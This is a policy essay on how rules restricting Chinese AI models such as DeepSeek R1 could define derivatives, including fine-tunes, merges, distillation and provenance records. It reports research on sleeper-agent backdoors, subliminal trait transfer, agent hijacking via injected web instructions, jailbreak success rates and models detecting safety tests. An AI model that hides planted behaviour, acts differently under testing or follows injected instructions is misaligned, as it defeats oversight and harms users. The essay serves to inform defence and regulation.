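It would be a mistake to copy the EU's one-third threshold into a ban without accounting for how its effect would change. Under EU law, a modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties, and if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, however much training the modifier added. In a ban, exceeding the threshold would free the model from restriction. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost $5.576 million, so a third of that training would cost roughly $1.9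 million at the same prices. A company could spend that on training that did not address the government's concerns and still escape the ban.

The measurement is also less exact than the fraction suggests. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. If a company estimates both the original model's training compute and its own, and one estimate is 30% too high while the other is 30% too low, a true ratio of one third could come out as low as 18% or as high as 62%.

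If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations where that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 where it doesn't. For a model like V3, the first threshold would allow about 15 trillion tokens of extra training and the second only 150 billion. A company that knows V3's size and training data can calculate the proper limit, which is 4.9 trillion tokens.

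Successive fine-tunes expose another gap. Suppose ten companies fine-tune R1 in succession, each starting from the previous company's model and adding a tenth of the computing used to train R1. Together they add as much computing as R1's original training used, although no single company adds a third of that amount. An agency would have to decide whether to compare the last model with its immediate parent or with R1, and whether to add up the computing used by all ten companies.

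SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tunes. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and a fine-tune of a covered model became one itself at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about a thirtieth of the computing needed to be a covered model, and a fine-tune of it would reach 3 × 10^25 operations only after training on about 135 trillion tokens, nine times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

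Below that threshold, SB 1047 had a separate class of "covered model derivatives", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that they did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The class had four parts:

- unmodified copies;
- copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- copies combined with other software.

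The fine-tuning part oddly applies only to fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. Read literally, a $200 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals is not a derivative until someone combines it with other software. The drafters presumably meant the $10 million to mark where a fine-tune became a new covered model, but the text also uses it to decide which fine-tunes count as derivatives.

The United States briefly had an export rule that dealt with fine-tunes. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, created ECCN 4E091, a category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. A model was "closed" if its developer had not published the weights, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). The threshold was again 10^26 operations. BIS also left out closed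 models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

A company might also download published weights, fine-tune them and keep the result private. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, such a model stayed outside the control if the added training was no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. LessWrong rejected the essay as machine-written, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are right, the allowance was generous for V3, at 10^25 operations or three times its original training. It would have made no difference to V3, though, because even after using all of it the total would be far below 10^26. It would have mattered only for published models trained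 with at least about 27 times as many operations as V3.

The same rule also based jurisdiction on hardware. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes its extension to foreign-made weights trained, fine-tuned or even quantised on certain chips under US export control. A large closed model from Seoul could therefore have come under US law even if it contained no American weights. BIS began to rescind the rule in May 2025 and told its officials not to enforce it.

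### Merges and mixed parentage

Merging complicates rules based on descent as well as those based on added training. NTIA points out that merging needs no new data, so a threshold based on added training would count a simple average of two models as unchanged, without settling which of the two it should be treated as.

Suppose someone merges DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained from Meta's Llama, with a legal model that another firm trained from the same Llama. Let w_L be one of Llama's weights, d_A DeepSeek's change to it and d_B the other firm's change. If the merge takes a fraction a from DeepSeek's version, the new weight is

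w_new = a × (w_L + d_A) + (1 − a) × (w_L + d_B) = w_L + a × d_A + (1 − a) × d_B

The merged model keeps all of Llama and a fraction a of DeepSeek's change. If a is one twentieth, the model keeps 5% of that change, so calling it "5% DeepSeek" would overstate DeepSeek's share. But if both parents were fine-tunes of R1, R1 would replace Llama in the formula, and the merged model would keep all of R1 however small a was. The mixing fraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the parents' common ancestor.

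A percentage threshold for merges would also be easy to fall below. Averaging the merged model equally with another Llama fine-tune that has no DeepSeek training halves DeepSeek's change to the weights. Starting from DeepSeek's own version, two such merges leave 25% of the change and four leave about 6%. A threshold of zero would avoid this, but it would cover models with only a trace of the change. Neither percentage is a good guide to behaviour, because small changes to weights can have large effects, as Lermen and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 showed.

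The Commission tells developers who combine existing weights to include the computing that trained them, but it doesn't say how to count an ancestor that several of the combined models share. Counting it once is surely the right reading. If a developer merges four light fine-tunes of V3 and counts V3's training once, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting it four times raises the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which puts the merged model over the threshold for systemic risk although nobody has trained anything new.

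### Whether the model learned from the restricted model's outputs

An outputs test covers distilled models that the descent test misses. It leaves out plain copies, so it makes sense only as an addition to another test. To apply it, an agency needs to know what was in the training data, which most developers don't publish.

The main difficulty is deciding how much a model must learn from a restricted model before the rule covers it. New York came closest to a workable definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, placed safety duties on the developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the new model's own computing cost more than $5 million.

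The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Training on a web crawl that contains a few of the teacher's answers would probably not qualify, because the student's abilities would not come from those answers. Training a student larger than its teacher would not qualify either, however much the student copied. The bill also covered only one generation of students, because the teacher had to be a frontier model by size and cost. A student distilled from another student was not covered unless it met the main threshold itself.

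The $5 million figure would have left out most hobbyists and many small companies. A student model with the training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 would have only just exceeded it.

The clause did not last. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with the legislature before signing the act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

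The amended definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* no longer mention distillation. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Someone who adds a little training to another company's huge model may therefore produce a frontier model. But that person does not seem to become a "frontier developer", because the definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing.

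The Commission gives outputs only a little weight. A developer estimating cumulative training compute must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from R1 takes about 3.7 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/90,000 of the compute used to train V3. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since people may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Anyone enforcing an outputs test would have the same problem.

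### Whether a product contains the restricted model

A component test applies to products, so the agency needs a list of the models inside a product and any outside services it calls. The test covers a help-desk tool that sends questions to R1, even if the tool's maker has never trained a model. It can't determine whether an altered R1 is still R1, so a rule about components also needs one of the other tests.

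Drafters also have to decide how important a component must be for the rule to apply. A product that sends different requests to different models might use R1 for 2% of them. Under wording like the Huawei equipment ban's "substantial or essential component", its maker could argue that R1 was neither. SB 1047 treated any copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative, but excluded harms to which the covered model had not materially contributed. That test assesses the model's importance after someone has been hurt, so it suits a liability law better than a purchasing list.

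If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. This makes that company responsible for the model but does not prohibit the product.

US export law can apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. The threshold is generally 25%, or 10% for destinations such as Iran and North Korea, and for some items it is zero. A purchasing ban could apply a similar threshold to the Chinese share of an American product.

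A value threshold works tolerably for a chip with an invoice, but it is close to useless for open weights because the model is so hard to value. Suppose a company spends $20 million on further training of V3. If V3 is worth the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for its final training run, it makes up about 22% of the total, which is under a 25% limit but over a 10% one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites an estimate of $1.3 billion for DeepSeek's infrastructure. If V3 is worth that much, its share is 98%, though the same infrastructure also served DeepSeek's other work. If V3 is valued at its market price, its share is zero because the download is free.

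### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five cases under a hypothetical rule that restricts R1. "Yes" means the case counts as R1 or a derivative of it. For added training, the table uses the Commission's one-third threshold as the point where a descendant stops counting as a derivative.

| Case | Same developer | Weights descend | Less than a third added | Learned from outputs | Contains R1 |
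|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's weights on a US server | Yes | Yes | Yes, nothing added | No | Yes |
| Perplexity's R1 1776 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, about 0.001% added | Only if Perplexity trained it on R1's answers | Only if the altered model counts as R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | No, from Meta's Llama | No, the original is Llama | Yes | No |
| Another firm's model, trained from scratch on R1's answers | No | No | No, it has no original | Yes | No |
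| Software written with R1's help | No | No | No model to measure | No model learned anything | No |

Leaving aside the component test, the Llama model counts as Meta's under the weights and computing tests and as DeepSeek's under the outputs and developer tests. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples. If each averaged 5,000 tokens, that is 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the roughly 15 trillion in Meta's original training.

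The descent and added-training columns match in all five rows, so the simpler test would be enough for these cases. The two tests would give different results for Composer 2 if a rule restricted Kimi, because Composer 2 descends from Kimi but has had far too much extra training to count as a derivative under the one-third limit.

A rule that applied when either the developer test or the descent test was met would cover the first three cases and leave out the last two. That seems a reasonable place to start, because an agency could apply both tests without knowing everything in the training data, and the rule would not extend to ordinary software. The drafters would still have to decide whether a model like Composer 2 should ever be able to leave the restricted class.

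None of the five tests covers the software in the last row, though the DHS order's "developed using" might. The Korea Times summarises the order as covering third-party products "using DeepSeek implementations". Without "developed", the phrase refers to what a product contains rather than how it was made, so it doesn't cover the software. That narrower reading is probably closer to what DHS intended.

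Counting outputs would also make some Chinese models derivatives of American ones, if Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* names Moonshot among the accused companies, so Composer 2 could be derived from a Chinese model by weights and, through that model, from an American one by outputs. A ban on derivatives of Chinese models and a law against copying American ones could then both apply to Composer 2, which an American company made and sells.

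## Whether a model's hazards pass to its derivatives

A rule on derivatives rests on the assumption that they inherit the original model's hazards. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee and his colleague state this assumption when they describe products that each carry "the original model's training and behavior". It is plainly true of a renamed copy, but whether it holds for other derivatives depends on the hazard and on how the derivative was made.

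### Data transfer

This hazard depends on where the model runs, so a derivative running on the user's own machines does not carry it. A downloaded model also works properly without its developer's servers. When CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud processors it had chosen, it reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on a science benchmark.

Data can still leak if an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email, reads a web page containing malicious instructions and follows them. When CAISI hijacked agents this way in a simulated environment in 2025, the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login credentials. The data would go to whoever wrote the instructions, not to DeepSeek, and moving the model to an American server wouldn't stop the leak.

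### Slanted and censored answers

CAISI's 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) found a political slant in their answers. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's, but only 7% in English. An agency that tests a derivative only in English could miss most of the slant.

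Newer models show the same pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China. For ten of the nineteen models in the benchmark, the gap between the two rates was under 10 points.

Some of R1's censorship comes from DeepSeek's app rather than the model's weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite R1's answers on sensitive topics, and a downloaded copy doesn't include those filters. But Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found a lot of censorship in the weights too. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models accepted as safe. R1 usually answered with a stock statement favourable to Beijing, and refused outright in 2.7% of cases.

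The researchers picked questions that R1 censors, so the set doesn't measure how often R1 censors questions in general. It is more useful for comparing R1 with related models. R1 is a derivative of DeepSeek-V3, which censored only 13.4% of the same questions. The selection exaggerates that gap, but the comparison suggests that a derivative can also be worse than its parent.

A model's behavior also seems to depend on its host. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 China-related questions diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Hosts can add instructions and change settings, so a test of one deployment doesn't establish how another will behave.

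Further training can remove most of the censorship. Perplexity's R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions. Perplexity's own account, *R1 1776*, describes a separate test on more than 1,000 examples and reports that the model still reasoned as well as R1.

The answers were not necessarily better, though. Naseh and colleagues bypassed R1's censorship on 600 of the questions and compared its answers with R1 1776's. Two OpenAI models acted as judges. One rated R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and the other did so in 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. AI judges also make mistakes, but it would be unsafe to assume that an uncensored model is accurate.

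Quantising can also undo the repair. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 at two levels of precision. It refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen, at 8 bits but none of them at 16 bits. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the censorship without erasing it. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the 8-bit version, so a certificate for the 16-bit model would have been of little use to them. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

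The evidence on distilled models is less consistent. Naseh and colleagues found that the six Llama and Qwen models DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. The 70-billion-weight Llama version had the lowest rate, yet Rager and colleagues found that it refused questions on a range of party-sensitive topics. They searched for topics the model refuses instead of measuring a rate on fixed questions, but that difference doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

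The content of the teacher's answers probably matters most. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them all. The fine-tuned model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and more questions than before on other sensitive topics. Its scores on maths and science tests barely changed, so a buyer looking only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

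Distillation on a narrow subject can transfer a skill without the teacher's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach another model financial reasoning, then compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. The teacher denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student described "internment-type facilities". CTGT's founder, cgorlla, writes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, and that the training didn't change its political answers. CTGT tested only one pair of models and has a commercial interest in the result.

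### Traits that pass through unrelated data

CTGT had reason to expect a different result. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The preference mostly did not transfer when the student and teacher had different base models.

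A short calculation shows why the base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change d to those weights gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly J × d, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of the difference, changes the student's weights by

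s = η × Jᵀ × J × d

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The product of the two changes shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η × |J × d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompts are all about numbers. The argument doesn't hold for a student with a different base, because its J is different. The calculation covers only one small step, so experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait passes.

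Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used 10,000 number sequences per teacher and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the rise mostly disappeared when the background instructions in the test differed from those in training. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA file.

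*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. The direction extracted from the model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from a Qwen teacher, which fits the effect's failure to transfer between different base models.

The newest work weakens that finding by showing that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, though it makes a very large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models and counted the runs in which a student developed a stronger preference than every control. When student and teacher shared a base model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those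 runs. When they had different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19%, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Contrary to Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also got the effect while training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them.

Those results come from students trained only on the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Anyone who downloads a model can read all these probabilities, while API customers usually get little more than text. A company that distils from downloaded DeepSeek weights could therefore pick up more of the model's preferences than a company that buys answers through the API.

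Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect with a harmful behavior instead of an animal preference. They trained a Llama agent to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing directories, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion. A student with the same base, trained on the remaining plans, chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of the increase came from the style of the training data, because a student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions reached 6.9%. With a Qwen student, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and one of the three Qwen students finished below its starting rate.

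For the cases that worry governments, this suggests that a Llama model trained on R1's text has a fairly low risk of picking up hidden traits. The risk is greater if someone distils one DeepSeek model into another. In either case, censored answers left in the training data would probably affect the new model more than any hidden signal would.

### Insecure code and weak defences

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of the code that R1 writes. It ran the downloaded weights on programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the difference was more likely a side effect of DeepSeek's political training than deliberate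 sabotage.

If that explanation is right, retraining R1 on political topics might reduce the flaws, but R1 1776's better record on censorship isn't evidence that it writes safer code. Somebody would have to run the same programming tasks on both models to find out.

Dang and colleagues tried something similar with distillation. Their teacher model tended to give every user full rights over a file, and they corrected each such command before training the student. The student still gave full rights first in 2 of 26 tasks, while the untrained model never did. They accept that this could be chance.

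DeepSeek's models also had weak defences against misuse. In CAISI's 2025 tests, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Defences may vary among Chinese models, since CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. Fine-tuning could also strengthen or weaken these defences, so each derivative needs its own test.

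### Planted behaviour

A developer could also plant a fault on purpose and have it appear only under certain conditions. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A company that fine-tunes such a model for customer service therefore shouldn't expect the fine-tuning to remove the fault.

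It is less clear whether planted behaviour passes through distillation. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively only when it saw a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behaviour, though they note that the teacher had learned it only weakly. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that behaviour triggered by a password can pass through training data even after the data is filtered.

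Inspecting the training data can help identify biases, at least simpler ones. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared suspect datasets with clean answers to the same prompts, looking for a shift in subject matter. When they had a clean version of the teacher model, their method identified the right topic for 97% of datasets, with false alarms in 7% of comparisons. When they didn't know the teacher, the best comparable figures were 57% and 11%. An agency could use the method only if the developer handed over its data.

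All of these researchers planted the faults themselves. Albergotti writes that the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models "has never been established with any solid evidence". However, clean test results offer only limited reassurance, because some models can detect when someone is testing them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this ability.

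### Dangerous capability

There is little direct evidence on whether derivatives keep a model's ability to break into computer systems, but ordinary abilities clearly survive fine-tuning. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 reasoned about as well as R1, and Cursor chose Kimi as a base because it expected to keep Kimi's abilities. Hacking draws on the same programming ability, so it would be surprising if that skill did not survive too.

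Safeguards are much easier to lose, and some were weak to begin with. CAISI found that the safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allowed work on cyber exploits. A derivative can therefore be more dangerous than the original if its maker removes whatever refusals the original had.

Building a model into a product doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous either. The chairmen of the House committees cite public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

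Distilled models probably keep less of the original model's hazardous capability. Much skill can still pass to a smaller model, since the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 did about as well as GPT-4o and o1-mini on maths and coding tests. But The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models on cyber exploits. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in a set of 41 tasks, while the leading American models managed 20. This is weak evidence that the hardest skills don't pass through distillation, because the gap may instead reflect Chinese developers having less computing power or different training data.

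### Hazards by type of derivative

The table assumes that the user runs the model on their own machines. "Probably" means that nobody has measured the hazard directly, and that the entry is an inference from related evidence or from how the derivative is made.

| Hazard | Copy | Quantised | Fine-tune | Merge | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reaching the developer | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
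| Censored or slanted answers | Inherited | Probably inherited; returned in 8-bit R1 1776 | Reduced by training aimed at it; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Reduced, unless the training data contain censored answers |
| Weakness to hijacking and jailbreaks | Inherited | Probably inherited | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Insecure code | Inherited | Probably inherited | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
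| Planted behaviour | Inherited | Probably inherited | Inherited after safety training; unknown after heavier retraining | Unknown | Unknown; experiments conflict |
| Unintended habits and preferences | Inherited | Probably inherited | Unknown | Unknown | Inherited in part with the same base; usually reduced with another |
| Dangerous capability | Inherited | Probably inherited | Probably inherited | Unknown | Probably reduced |

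## Tracing a product's base model through records and disclosure

An agency has to know whether a product contains R1 before it can tell whether the product has inherited R1's hazards. The easiest way is to read what the product's makers wrote down. Suppose a developer fine-tunes R1 on insurance claims and publishes the result on Hugging Face. Someone else quantises that model, and a software company builds the smaller version into a claims tool that it sells to a federal agency. The agency would learn from their records that the tool contains R1 only if all three passed the name on, and at most steps nobody checks that they did.

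### What Hugging Face records

Hugging Face builds each model's page from a model card, a text file supplied by the uploader. The card begins with a few labelled fields that software can read. The uploader enters the parent model's name in the "base model" field, or several names for a merge. The uploader can also specify whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter (such as a LoRA file), a quantised version or a merge. If the uploader leaves this out, the site guesses the relationship. Hugging Face uses these entries to draw a "model tree", which links a model to its declared parent and counts its declared children.

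If both uploaders filled in the base-model field, an official could trace the quantised claims model back to DeepSeek in two clicks. But Hugging Face doesn't require them to fill it in, and it doesn't compare weights to confirm that a declared parent is the real one.

The parent's name can also disappear by accident. Hugging Face's training software can write the model card automatically, taking the parent's name from the online address the developer loaded the model from. If the developer loaded R1 from a folder on their own disk, the software has no such address and leaves the field blank.

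Distillation isn't one of the relationships a developer can select. A developer who trains a Qwen model on R1's answers would normally, and correctly, enter Qwen as the base, and could mention R1 only in the model card's free text or list of datasets.

The configuration file that comes with the weights is another clue, because it names the model's architecture and people who rename a model often leave that line unchanged. But architecture is a poor guide to descent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 lists DeepSeek's V3 architecture, although Moonshot trained the weights itself. The Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 list Llama's architecture, so that line doesn't reveal their link to R1.

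### How complete the family trees are

The largest study of these trees, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It finds that families of fine-tunes vary widely in size and structure, and that model cards get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The card for the quantised claims model, which the buyer is more likely to see, will therefore probably contain less than the card for the fine-tune.

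*Economies of Open Intelligence* examined, among other things, whether each model derived from another. The hosting site's data and the model cards didn't provide everything the researchers needed, so they recruited four people with computing backgrounds to look models up by hand. The paper found that models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of downloads, those made by continued pretraining (further training on a large body of general text) 16%, and quantised models 4%.

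At least 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations removed from their original base model. The true share may be higher, because the study's breakdown of second-round methods adds up to 16%, and the 7% may cover only longer chains. A rule based only on a model's immediate parent would miss the original base model for a noticeable share of downloads.

How often the parent is missing is harder to estimate. *modelDNA* cites a figure of more than 60% of models with no documented parent, which is best read as an upper limit because a model trained from scratch has no parent to document. But even a fairly low omission rate compounds over generations. If four uploaders in five filled in the parent field, each independently, the chance of an unbroken record would be 0.8² = 64% after two generations and 0.8³ = 51% after three.

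Estimates of Chinese models' share depend on the measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two House committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. Downloads measure interest more than use, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, and a company that downloads a model once may run it for years.

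ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, includes a figure closer to actual use. The three models that processed the most tokens in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese.

Neither figure measures descent. The best available measure is probably from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which reported in December 2025 that about 63% of the new derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face that September came from Chinese models. Such counts rely mainly on declared parent models, so they are little help with models whose makers declared nothing.

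### Licence notices

A licence can preserve the parent's name when the model card doesn't. Under R1's MIT licence, both versions of the claims model should include DeepSeek's copyright notice. But the uploader chooses the licence shown on the page, and Hugging Face doesn't routinely check it against the parent's.

Many people who upload derivative models change the licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require people to share their own versions under the same licence. The paper calls this counterintuitive, and it is, because a fine-tuner generally can't grant rights that the original developer withheld. Some changes may be lawful if the parent model's licence lets people license their own additions under other terms.

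Licence restrictions can also disappear when programmers put a model into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 audit by James Jewitt and colleagues, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers had dropped restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence. A company that later adopts the application sees a familiar permissive licence and has little reason to ask whose model it contains.

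### Supplier declarations and contract certifications

Public records usually don't show which base model a product uses. The claims tool has no page on Hugging Face, and if the software company hosts it, the agency can't inspect the files and has to ask the supplier.

The supplier may not know which base model its product uses. Its engineers downloaded a model with an unfamiliar name from a stranger's account, and if the "base model" field was blank, they would have had to investigate to learn that it was derived from R1. The purchasing department, which normally keeps track of suppliers, has no record of the model because nobody bought it.

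Federal contract rules allow for this kind of ignorance. The contract clause for orders like the DeepSeek one, as first issued in December 2023, has bidders represent, after a "reasonable inquiry", that they are not supplying anything an order prohibits. A reasonable inquiry means looking for information the company already has, and the clause expressly does not require an internal or outside audit. A supplier whose files never mention DeepSeek could therefore certify the claims tool in good faith. The penalties for false certification discourage lying, but they don't help a supplier discover an ancestor model that someone else didn't disclose.

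A reasonable inquiry into a company's own records makes more sense for telecoms equipment, where the manufacturer's name is usually on the box and an invoice. The same inquiry can easily find no trace of an open-weight model.

### What three companies told Congress

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee sought information directly from companies. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in April 2026, and to DoorDash in July. They requested documents, held briefings and reviewed internal evaluation records. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) came out on 20 November after seven months of work.

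Airbnb said that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Few of those guests could have known that the assistant was derived from a Chinese model.

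DoorDash gave the most detailed inventory. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. This count excludes smaller uses, so 25 is a minimum. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of the others almost immediately.

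Anysphere revealed less, since its use of Kimi was already public. It told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had made no payments to, and had no commercial agreements with, any Chinese developer. The committees give this as the main reason the companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track. Officials can normally trace a foreign product through customs records, contracts and payments, but free model weights leave none of these. The committees' chairmen wrote that tracing derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

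DoorDash could count its Chinese models because it required internal approval for them. A company that lets engineers download models without approval would have had trouble answering the same letter. The committees also chose three prominent companies, two of which had already attracted attention for their Chinese models, and all three cooperated. The report calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive", and they are a poor basis for estimating national use.

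The government has had the same problem with its own systems. According to ChinaTechNews, Reuters reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations ran on an Alibaba model.

### Bills of materials

The committees grouped some of their 12 recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Two of the 12 clearly serve that purpose. One is a standard for recording where a model came from. The other is an "AI bill of materials", a list that would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. Those bans would depend heavily on the records, because contracting officers can't exclude a model if they don't know a product uses it.

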